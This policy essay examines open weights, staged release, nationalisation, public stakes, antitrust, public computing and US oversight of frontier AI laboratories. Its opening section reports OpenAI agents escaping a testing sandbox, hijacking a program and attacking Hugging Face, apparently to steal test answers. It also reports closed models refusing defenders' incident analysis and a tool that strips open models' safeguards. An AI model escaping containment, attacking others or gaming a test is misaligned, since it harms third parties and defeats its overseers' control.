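In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment cut off from most of the internet. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a tool for downloading software, took over a poorly secured program elsewhere and used it to attack Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's summary. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The agents reached internal systems, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets apparently connected with the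 test. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's answers.

Supporters of open weights cite the attack because the defenders used an open model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reports that staff first sent records of the attack to commercial frontier models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They say this let them do in hours what would usually take days, and kept the attacker's data and the company's exposed credentials in-house.

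Some retellings exaggerate this. Hugging Face had access to the closed models it tried first, but they refused much of the work. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, not Mythos. Hugging Face's disclosure does not mention the company applying to a programme for vetted defenders. Zuckerberg wrote that companies such as Hugging Face had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities", but the disclosure describes using GLM-5.2 to work out what the attacker had done. It also calls the episode "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

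This is one incident, and nobody tested how a closed model with fewer refusals would have performed. It is still good evidence that a company under attack may not have time to apply for access to a less restricted model. Other defenders had also complained of frequent refusals. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hugging Face advises companies to prepare for an incident by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

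Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model carried out the attack while a Chinese one helped the defenders. If the United States had already banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had to find another model during the emergency.

The attack also shows a limit of restricted access. Vetting customers would not have helped, because one of the models involved was an internal prototype that no customer could use. OpenAI reportedly did not realise that its models were responsible until Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. But OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It could not have done this to other people's copies if it had published the weights.

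### Keeping attackers out

Closed providers can watch for misuse, close accounts and improve their safeguards after release. A company that publishes weights gives up these controls over the copies. Safeguards built into the model offer limited protection, because anyone who holds the weights can alter the model. Forkast describes a May 2026 investigation, involving the *Financial Times*, that used a free tool to remove the protections on major open-weight models in minutes. This account is second-hand, but the letter's signatories also accept that others can modify their models.

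A gatekeeper will still make mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a hacking model, of whom 100 are attackers and the rest are defenders. If the gatekeeper rejects 90% of the attackers and 10% of the defenders, it keeps out 90 attackers and 990 defenders. Restricting access is then worthwhile only if the average rejected attacker would have done more than 11 times as much harm as the average rejected defender would have prevented. That seems plausible for a model that can break into a power grid, but much less plausible for one that finds common mistakes in websites.

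The calculation also assumes that rejected criminals cannot get a similar model elsewhere. Once someone publishes one, restricting access no longer keeps the capability from the 90 attackers, but it still inconveniences the 990 defenders. Restrictions should therefore loosen as open models catch up. A company may be reluctant to loosen them if it profits from selling approved access.

### Privacy and the power to withdraw access

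The strongest political argument for open weights is that they can protect people whose own government is the attacker. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) describes a dissident planning a protest with an AI assistant. If she uses a company's online service, the company can read her questions, and a government may demand them or a spy may steal them. Her questions stay on her laptop if she runs an open model there instead. Closed services also usually require a payment card from a trusted bank, which many people under authoritarian governments do not have.

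Gladstein has worked with the Human Rights Foundation to train activists, and says they have used AI to build tools for organising protests more securely and for helping prisoners' families. These are selected successes, and he does not compare them with what activists could have done without AI. Local models protect privacy well but may not favour dissidents overall, because the police can download the same models, may have better computers, and can seize activists' laptops.

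Gladstein asks why the top American AI companies oppose open weights, but OpenAI and Google signed the letter supporting them. His privacy argument holds whatever the companies' motives, because even a company that sincerely wants to help dissidents can receive a lawful demand for the dissidents' data.

A company can also end the service under government pressure, because of a change in policy or by mistake. The faulty Daybreak checks and the suspension of Mythos 5 did not target dissidents, but they show how quickly users can lose a tool through no fault of their own. The user of an open model can keep running it even if the publisher changes its mind. Criminals can keep running it too, and no rule can reserve that ability for people who deserve it.

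### Do open weights spread power?

Publishing a model's weights gives many people access to it but only partly spreads the ability to develop models. A hospital can adapt an open model to its own records, and a university can study one without the developer's permission, but they usually cannot afford to train a leading model from scratch. Open weights also do not change who makes or owns the chips. TSMC would still dominate chip packaging, and the same five companies would still own most of the world's AI computing power.

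The publisher also decides what to release and when to stop. Meta went more than a year without a new open model before Glimmer. Meta trained Glimmer using a closed model that it still controls, so Glimmer's users depended on Meta for its quality and will depend on someone else to build a better successor. Running a good model takes money too. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the agents activists need.

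If open models always stay several months behind closed ones, the gap matters more the faster capability improves. In Cotra's illustration, a six-month lead makes the best closed model about 41% better than the best open one if capability doubles each year, and 64 times better if it doubles each month. Zuckerberg himself calls a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". If he is right, publishing older models would not stop a laboratory from using its newest one to dominate everyone else.

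Open weights still help by giving people an alternative. It is harder to overcharge a customer who can switch to a decent open model, and a defender whom one company has refused can use an open model instead. But open weights do not give customers as much power as the laboratory. Spreading power further would require rivals with their own computing power, or rules that make the leading laboratories share better models.

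### Releasing in stages

Delayed or staged release is meant to capture some of the benefits of both policies. The developer first gives a model to selected defenders, then lets more people apply, and finally publishes the weights or offers the service generally. If the first users discover something dangerous, the developer can still stop before the final stage. Glasswing and Daybreak resemble the early stages, but neither commits its company to ever publishing weights.

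The stages work only if each one actually follows the last, and Astra's delayed extension to Daybreak Blue shows how easily a planned stage can slip. A fixed date would prevent a developer from postponing release indefinitely, but it might arrive before defenders had patched the worst flaws. A better rule might set a date but let an independent reviewer extend it if the developer shows which specific danger remains. The reviewer could also hear appeals from defenders who were refused access, and give companies under attack temporary access within hours.

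No developer fully controls how long defenders have to prepare. If one company plans to wait 12 months but a foreign rival publishes an equally capable model after five, defenders get five months. Waiting the other seven months would then do little except handicap people who follow the rules. The reviewer should therefore compare a model with those already available, so that developers can release weak models quickly but hold back any that would give attackers something new.

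Staged release suits models that can hack better than models that can design biological weapons, because software fixes reach people much faster than vaccines do. If a model can design a dangerous virus, the developer may have to hold back the last stage until physical defences exist.

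## Public ownership, antitrust and public computing

Publishing a model's weights does little to weaken the companies that train the best models or own most of the chips. To reduce their power, a government could take over the laboratories, use antitrust law to break up the industry, or build large public computers. Public ownership of the laboratories would recentralise power in the state, while the other two measures would rebalance it.

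### Nationalising the laboratories

In October 2026 the American journalist Spencer Ackerman called for the government to take over the country's AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. He adds that outsiders cannot see into the laboratories, so they cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could wipe out humanity or just committing fraud. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so three days later he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 against them.

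Ackerman had explained how this might work a year earlier, in Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. The Act lets the president put military orders ahead of other customers' and direct the supply of scarce goods. It also used to allow the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry to keep it producing during a labour dispute. Ackerman concedes that outright nationalisation may be impossible under the Act. He would wait until the AI companies ran out of money, then offer them contracts at almost confiscatory prices or put them into receivership, where an outside manager runs a failing company.

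The timing of a takeover matters because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Shares in a bankrupt company are worth little, but OpenAI is seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. That is about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year. Ackerman suggests that threatening to add judges to the Supreme Court might persuade it to drop the steel precedent. But a president who could pressure the court into this would have removed one of the main checks on how he or she used the laboratories.

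Some defence contractors also want the government to have the final say. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, thinks the government should hold power over AI and companies should not shape foreign policy (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). Alex Karp of Palantir, another defence contractor, told his peers in June that the people who want to nationalise the laboratories had momentum (Fortune, 2026). Futurism reported in March that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called nationalisation unlikely on the current trajectory.

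Nationalisation would let officials order, stop or inspect any training run at the laboratories they took over. This would help limit diffusion, because a single owner could hold back a dangerous model without worrying about losing customers. But the government would be inspecting itself. The Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1946, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. An op-ed in The Hill cites the commission as a warning that public control stifles innovation, but it is a better warning about governments inspecting their own work.

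Nationalisation might also fail if many researchers leave. A government can seize weights and buildings, but not the few thousand people who know how to build the next model.

### Public stakes and golden shares

President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories in October, according to Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?*, but his administration has bought into private companies on an unusual scale. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* lists 43 deals worth around $30 billion, many of which rest on untested legal authority. In the largest chip deal, the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel in August 2025. That stake was worth roughly $41 billion in late October 2026.

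OpenAI discussed offering the government a 5% stake in July, and Altman suggested other AI companies contribute similar stakes to a public fund, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026). At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, OpenAI's stake would be worth $70 billion. Trump has since said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and is considering one in Nvidia. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected, saying Nvidia does not need government aid.

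Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. His bill would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on any AI company with yearly sales above $200 million. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The public would own half of each company, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block harmful decisions. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

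The companies would pay with newly issued shares, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 for the public to own half of it. If it issued only 50, the public would own a third.

A golden share is a single share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. The US government has one in US Steel, according to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026). Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, notes that some people want governments to hold golden shares in AI companies, with a veto when public safety is threatened.

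These forms of ownership would give the government very different powers over a training run.

| Form of ownership | Order a run | Stop a run | Inspect a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, but outsiders might not be able to |
| Half the shares and half the board | Not alone | Yes, if the board has to approve the run | Probably, through its directors |
| Golden share | No | Only on grounds written into the share | Only if its terms say so |
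| Small stake with no board seat, as at Intel | No | No | No |

The second row depends on the board seats, because shareholders rarely vote on what a company trains. A small stake raises money but does almost nothing about safety. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders asks for equal representation on each board. A golden share would be the cheapest way to get a veto, but its terms would have to keep making sense as training methods changed.

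Large public stakes in AI companies create a conflict of interest. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but he also promises everyone more than $1,000 a year from the fund. Paying out 5% of a $7 trillion fund would give each American about $1,030. If a pause cut the companies' value by a fifth, the payment would fall to about $820, and voters might punish the politicians who allowed it. Most of these companies also spend more than they earn, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake in the companies would shrink from 50% to about 30% in ten years.

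### Joining state power to corporate power

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies, and "soft" versions such as government stakes and profit-sharing. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets discover which ideas work by letting many firms try them, whereas under government ownership officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad-based taxes and regulation that applies to everyone.

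In the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, Thierer also argues that companies would spend more time pleasing politicians than customers, and that politicians would gain influence over the models' output. He adds that unprofitable companies might expect a bailout from a government that owned part of them. Fortune similarly uses the phrase "a bailout in a blazer" to describe a public stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year.

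The argument about discovery is convincing against full nationalisation but much weaker against a 5% stake, which would leave the same companies competing. It also depends on competition lasting. If automated research put one company far ahead of the rest, customers would have few alternatives, whoever owned it.

Thierer's worry about political influence is better supported. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law Ackerman hopes to use against the companies' owners, to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Warren and Kim said Congress did not pass the Act so that officials could extort companies that refused to help with surveillance or "killer robots".

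In November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him. According to Sen, the White House said Trump had been "totally involved", while Huang denied that Trump had pressured the board. Sen also reports that Trump owned about 370,000 Nvidia shares at the end of September, so he could profit from decisions about the company.

The government had no stake in Anthropic or Nvidia, so this kind of influence does not require public ownership. But ownership would add votes and board seats to the powers officials already have. An independent commission like the one Sanders proposes would help, provided the president could not dismiss its members at will. Non-voting shares would avoid giving officials this extra power, but would also give the public no say over training.

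Luckey wants AI to be "in the hands of the people", and Schiff noted that voters can at least replace a government. That is a good reason to prefer public control as long as elections work, but it is less reassuring if the main fear is that a government will use AI to make itself impossible to remove. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* agrees with Sanders that concentrated power is the most urgent risk from AI, but rejects his remedy.

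### Dividing the industry

Antitrust would leave the companies in private hands and limit what each can control. Myers West argued in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* (2024) that a handful of firms controlled the cloud services, data and labour needed to build large AI systems, and had shaped AI research for over a decade. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed remedies in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications) and borrow much of their approach from the law on railways, telephones and other utilities.

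**Structural separation** would stop a company from owning businesses in more than one layer. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud service, trains its own models and owns part of Anthropic, which is both its customer and its rival. A separated cloud company would have less reason to favour one laboratory over another. A related rule in Sanders's bill would make large companies split their AI businesses from their other businesses.

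**Non-discrimination** would require a cloud company to offer similar customers the same terms. If it charged its own laboratory $2 an hour for each chip and a rival $3, a rival renting 100,000 chips all year would pay $876 million more than the company's own laboratory would for the same number. Requiring equal prices would not fully solve this, because a company that pays itself $3 an hour only moves money between its own accounts. Equal prices also don't help a rival when all the chips are already reserved. Non-discrimination therefore works better with separation.

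**Interoperability** would let customers move their data and software to another provider cheaply. The telephone network is a good precedent, because its owners had to connect with others and give them equal access. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell* credits these duties with helping ARPANET, the research network of the late 1960s, grow into the internet. Congress tried to go further in 1996 by opening local telephone markets to competitors. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) concludes from this that rules should address how owners behave, because technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to specify the details. A weakness of this approach is that behaviour is the easiest thing for a powerful company to disguise.

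**Merger control** would prevent new concentrations from forming. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block it. Blocking a merger is simpler than breaking up a company later, though buyers can get round merger control. In 2024, for example, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection and licensed its technology without buying the company.

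Partial investments are harder to classify. In January 2025 FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity and some rights to share revenue, be consulted or restrict the laboratories' choices. The laboratories had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for others to get computing power and for the laboratories to switch providers, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about rivals. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

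The best-known actions in the months that followed were cautious, and none separated a cloud company from an AI laboratory. In March 2025 the British competition authority decided that Microsoft did not have enough control over OpenAI for their partnership to count as a merger. That month the US Justice Department dropped its demand, in its case about Google's search monopoly, that Google sell its AI investments. In September the judge in that case barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app. In October OpenAI negotiated an end to Microsoft's right of first refusal over its new computing contracts.

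It is also unclear which layer most needs dividing. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt paper, argues that an AI oligopoly would shut out start-ups and raise costs for taxpayers. In his notes on the paper, the engineer Glenn Lockwood asks which layer this oligopoly would be in. Akimitsu's scores suggest chip packaging and lithography, which are far more concentrated than the market for models. But the dominant firms in those layers, TSMC and ASML, are foreign, so an American court would struggle to break them up.

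### Racing and security after a break-up

If a court split one laboratory into two, both halves could start with copies of the same model. The break-up would disperse power, but it would also increase racing, since each half would have an equally capable rival and a reason to release its next model first. Diffusion would increase too, because thieves would have a second set of weights to steal.

Separating the layers has a milder effect. If Google had to sell its AI laboratory, the number of laboratories would stay the same. The new company would rent its computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, so its security would depend on the cloud provider's staff as well as its own. Without Google to cover its losses, it would need sales or new investors sooner, which might push it to develop AI faster. But it could no longer rely on cheap computing to outspend its rivals, which might slow it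 down.

A strict duty to serve everyone could also weaken security, because cloud companies would find it harder to turn away a customer they suspected of building a weapon. An exception for dangerous customers would solve this, but a cloud company might use it as an excuse to refuse its competitors, so an independent body would have to review refusals quickly.

Antitrust may be too slow. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020 and got a ruling on remedies almost five years later. A case of that length could still do some good if the most capable company stays only a few months ahead of its rivals, but it will end too late if automated research gives that company a decisive lead within a year. Merger control and non-discrimination rules are more promising in this respect, because they can apply before one company pulls ahead.

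### Building public computers

A government can also create a new holder of power by paying for computers that universities, public bodies and small companies can use. Britain's Isambard-AI, one of the larger examples, opened fully in Bristol in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips and cost £225 million (about $300 million). OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, which is roughly the cost of Isambard-AI every two days.

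Isambard-AI is still powerful enough to train a model that would have been impressive a few years ago. In three months, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a model released in 2023. But its users would have to give up all their other work on it during that time.

Whether Isambard-AI is too small depends on what it is used for. Running and testing a finished model takes far less computing than training one. University researchers could use Isambard-AI to look for dangerous abilities in open-weight models or to check companies' published claims. They could not use it to inspect a closed model unless the company gave them the weights, and weights stored on a shared university computer would be a tempting target for theft.

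Matching OpenAI's spending would cost the US government more than five times the annual budget of its National Science Foundation. A programme that large could compete with the laboratories, but it would start to resemble a single national project, with the same danger that its leaders would use it to dominate others. A small programme couldn't be used this way, but it could do little to stop a company capable of dominating others.

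The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* argues that public data centres would be slower and more expensive to build, because politicians would attach conditions such as union labour and American equipment. It also argues that whoever held office would influence which sources a public model relied on. The cost objection is probably right, though it matters less if the aim is independence rather than cheap computing. The second objection applies mainly to an official government model. If a public programme lends computing time to dozens of universities, each can build its own model and choose its own sources.

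Public computing also leaves the supply chain unchanged. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia chips, so Britain bought from one dominant company to gain independence from the others.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Kim compares public computing to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation that the US government founded in 1933. During the First World War, the government had begun building a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals in Alabama to make nitrates for explosives. In 1921 the car manufacturer Henry Ford offered to buy the factories and lease the dam, promising cheap fertiliser and a city with a million jobs. Congress rejected his offer, and the TVA later took over the site and built more dams. David Lilienthal, one of the TVA's first three directors, later chaired the consultants whose work led to the Baruch Plan.

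Supporters of the Tennessee Valley Authority saw its electricity prices as a yardstick that the public could use to judge what private companies charged. A public AI programme could similarly show what it costs to run a model, or how safe a developer can make one, which would make companies' claims easier to challenge.

In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (2014), the economists Patrick Kline and Enrico Moretti found that manufacturing jobs in the TVA's region kept growing long after the federal subsidies ended, and that the direct benefits to national productivity exceeded the programme's cost. But the further gains from industries clustering in the region seem to have come at the expense of other places. This is good evidence that public infrastructure can pay for itself, though we can learn little from it about whether the TVA made power less concentrated.

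The TVA mostly replaced private power with public power in its region. It bought out Tennessee's main private electricity company in 1939 and became the dominant supplier. It also remains open to political control. President Trump dismissed several of its directors in 2025, which left the board without enough members to make major decisions. Anyone designing a "TVA for AI" would need to guard against both dominance by a single public supplier and political control.

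A public computing programme would need repeated funding because AI chips fall behind within a few years, whereas a dam can generate electricity for a century. Electricity is also the same whoever sells it, so the Tennessee Valley Authority's prices were easy to compare with those of private companies. A cheap public AI model would be a much less useful yardstick if it performed worse than a private one.

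### Combining the remedies

*The Digital Gorilla* combines public computing with a separation of powers modelled on the US Constitution. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would centralise some powers, including public AI infrastructure, oversight bodies that can compel companies to hand over evidence, and bans on AI making certain decisions, such as criminal sentences. They would disperse others by having open-source, public and private developers compete, letting local communities refuse the use of AI systems in their area, and making any authority given to an AI system expire unless renewed.

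Combining the remedies covers some of the gaps in each. An oversight body with the power to demand evidence could inspect closed models that users of a public computer cannot see, and it could use public computers to test companies' claims. Competing developers would give the government several suppliers to choose from. But a local veto only affects where people use AI, so a town that refused to let its police use a model could not stop a company from training a more dangerous one elsewhere.

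Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would also let the balance change over time. They think temporary centralisation may be necessary when AI advances quickly and competition becomes a race to the bottom, and that authority should spread out again when central rules become too rigid. They suggest agreeing in advance on triggers for these changes, such as a measure of market concentration. This is sensible, but they do not set thresholds or say who would decide that an emergency had ended, and a government that had gained power during the emergency would have reason to prolong it.

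The choice of data could also determine whether a trigger took effect, because Akimitsu's score and Menlo's survey put the market for models on opposite sides of the American agencies' threshold. Companies would lobby hard over which data to use.

The paper warns of "governance theater", in which committees multiply but nothing gets decided, and calls for central bodies that are small and have real authority. But a small body with strong powers is easier for a president or a company to capture, so it would need its own budget and secure terms for its members, and courts would have to be able to overrule it.

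## Who oversees the laboratories in the United States

No single body oversees frontier laboratories in the United States. As of early December 2026, the federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that carry penalties. A bill in Congress would create a much stronger federal regulator, and the main dispute over it is whether stricter state laws should remain in force.

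| Overseer | Main power over the laboratories | Must companies comply? |
|---|---|---|
| NSA director and other federal officials | Test closed models for up to 30 days before release | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | Coordinate federal policy and report to the president | No |
| The companies' own boards and auditors | Check safety controls under the White House Accord | No |
| Federal export-control officials | Restrict who may use a model | Yes |
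| California, New York and Illinois | Demand published safety plans and reports of incidents | Yes, though some duties have yet to start |

The export-control directive against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that the government can quickly stop people from using a model. But export law is a poor substitute for a regular way of judging whether models are safe.

### Testing models before release

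In June President Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic-spying service, decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The final order does not require companies to get a licence or clearance, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* points out.

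A Commerce Department centre, CAISI, already tested models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm.

Officials spent two months turning the order into a detailed framework, which they discussed with leading companies at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, outlined it based on other reports and accounts from people familiar with the process. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national-security risk, but officials have not clearly defined either term. During the review, the company must keep the model in a high-security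 environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though their developers would be unlikely to volunteer them anyway. Officials can download and test an open model once its developer publishes it, but by then nobody can recall it. Some American developers of open models complain that customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

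The framework also does little about models that companies use internally, because companies submit a model only when it is nearly ready to launch. If a laboratory uses a new model for its own research for three months before submitting it, the limits on employees' access start three months late. This gap is serious because the attack on Hugging Face involved a prototype that OpenAI had not released. The reported terms also give reviewers no power to stop a release, even if they find something alarming on the last day. They would have to persuade the company or use another law.

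Critics who agree on little else have objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer, who also opposes public stakes in AI companies, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wants a civilian agency to do the job. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in writing AI law.

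Some secrecy is justified, because a developer could train a model to pass tests it had seen, but this doesn't justify hiding the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners, so it can give some firms a head start over their competitors, and outsiders cannot check its reasons.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, not only for systems that surpass people.) Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) sets out the four layers of checks that the one-page document asks for:

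- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it directly. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so the six companies could pass very different audits.

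Arnold & Porter describes indirect ways to enforce the promises. If a listed company told investors that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had, the Securities and Exchange Commission could treat this as misrepresentation. Customers could also write the four layers into contracts, and courts might come to see them as the ordinary standard of care. These routes work best against a company that lies about its audits, and would do much less against one that hired a lenient auditor and reported the results honestly.

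The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies and announced some deadlines, which CNA (2026) reports.

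| By | The companies should |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates make the Accord easier to judge, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so the first auditors may have little to check against. The White House statement, as CNA reports it, mentions no penalty for missing a date and no duty to publish what the auditors find.

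### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

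The Force's known duties are to coordinate federal policy, consult companies and the public, and write a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Nobody has announced that it can license, inspect or stop a laboratory, but its members have powers in their main jobs. For example, Ferguson's agency can sue companies that deceive consumers.

The membership also raises concerns about independence. The Pentagon buys AI from the laboratories, and Hegseth's reported threat to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms shows how its interests as a customer could conflict with its role as an overseer. Kupor used to be a managing partner at a16z, an investor in OpenAI. All four members serve in Trump's administration, so the Force offers little protection against a president who wants to use AI to gain power.

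The Justice Department has set up a separate task force to coordinate its own AI cases. The task force has asked federal prosecutors to notify it before they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges. The National Law Review finds no express requirement that prosecutors get approval, but expects that notification could slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another place to intervene. This would centralise authority inside the executive branch without giving anyone a new way to check the laboratories.

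### What the states require

State law is currently the main source of binding safety duties for the laboratories. California's SB 53 of 2025 was the model for laws in New York and Illinois. All three laws make large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers them very similar, except that Illinois also requires audits.

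| Law | Starts | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | State emergency office and attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | New office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | State emergency agency, attorney general and outside auditors | Fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |

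The Illinois law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The federal testing framework mostly misses risks from internal use. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits and the duty to publish a safety plan start only in 2028.

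The fines are small for the biggest companies. OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 averages about $5.7 million an hour, so a $1 million fine equals roughly ten minutes of it and a $3 million fine about half an hour. The laws probably deter companies more by forcing them to make public promises than by fining them, because customers, investors and courts can react when a company breaks a promise.

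In September California passed two laws about the people who check AI systems. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set requirements for independent verification organisations, which test AI systems and assess their risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as voluntary in a statement from his office, so a laboratory that never seeks verification faces no penalty under it. AB 1405 regulates auditors more than laboratories, creating a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence and integrity, as CIO Dive reports.

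California has until 1 January 2028 to certify its first verifiers, and Illinois's audit requirement begins the same day. Illinois could save work by accepting California's certificates, but the first Illinois audits may come too soon for that.

### Can outside evaluators be independent?

The Accord, the Illinois law and the bill in Congress all depend on outside evaluators. The developers have also promised to let evaluators work inside their laboratories, as the Townhall column on pacing the frontier reported. This goes further than the Accord, which calls for an external evaluator but does not require the company to let the evaluator work on site.

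An embedded evaluator could watch how staff use an unreleased model, ask why they overrode a warning, and notice when a temporary experiment becomes routine, whereas an annual auditor would probably see only the records. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they see or ask them to leave, and may do so just when they find something serious. Evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may also become reluctant to criticise them.

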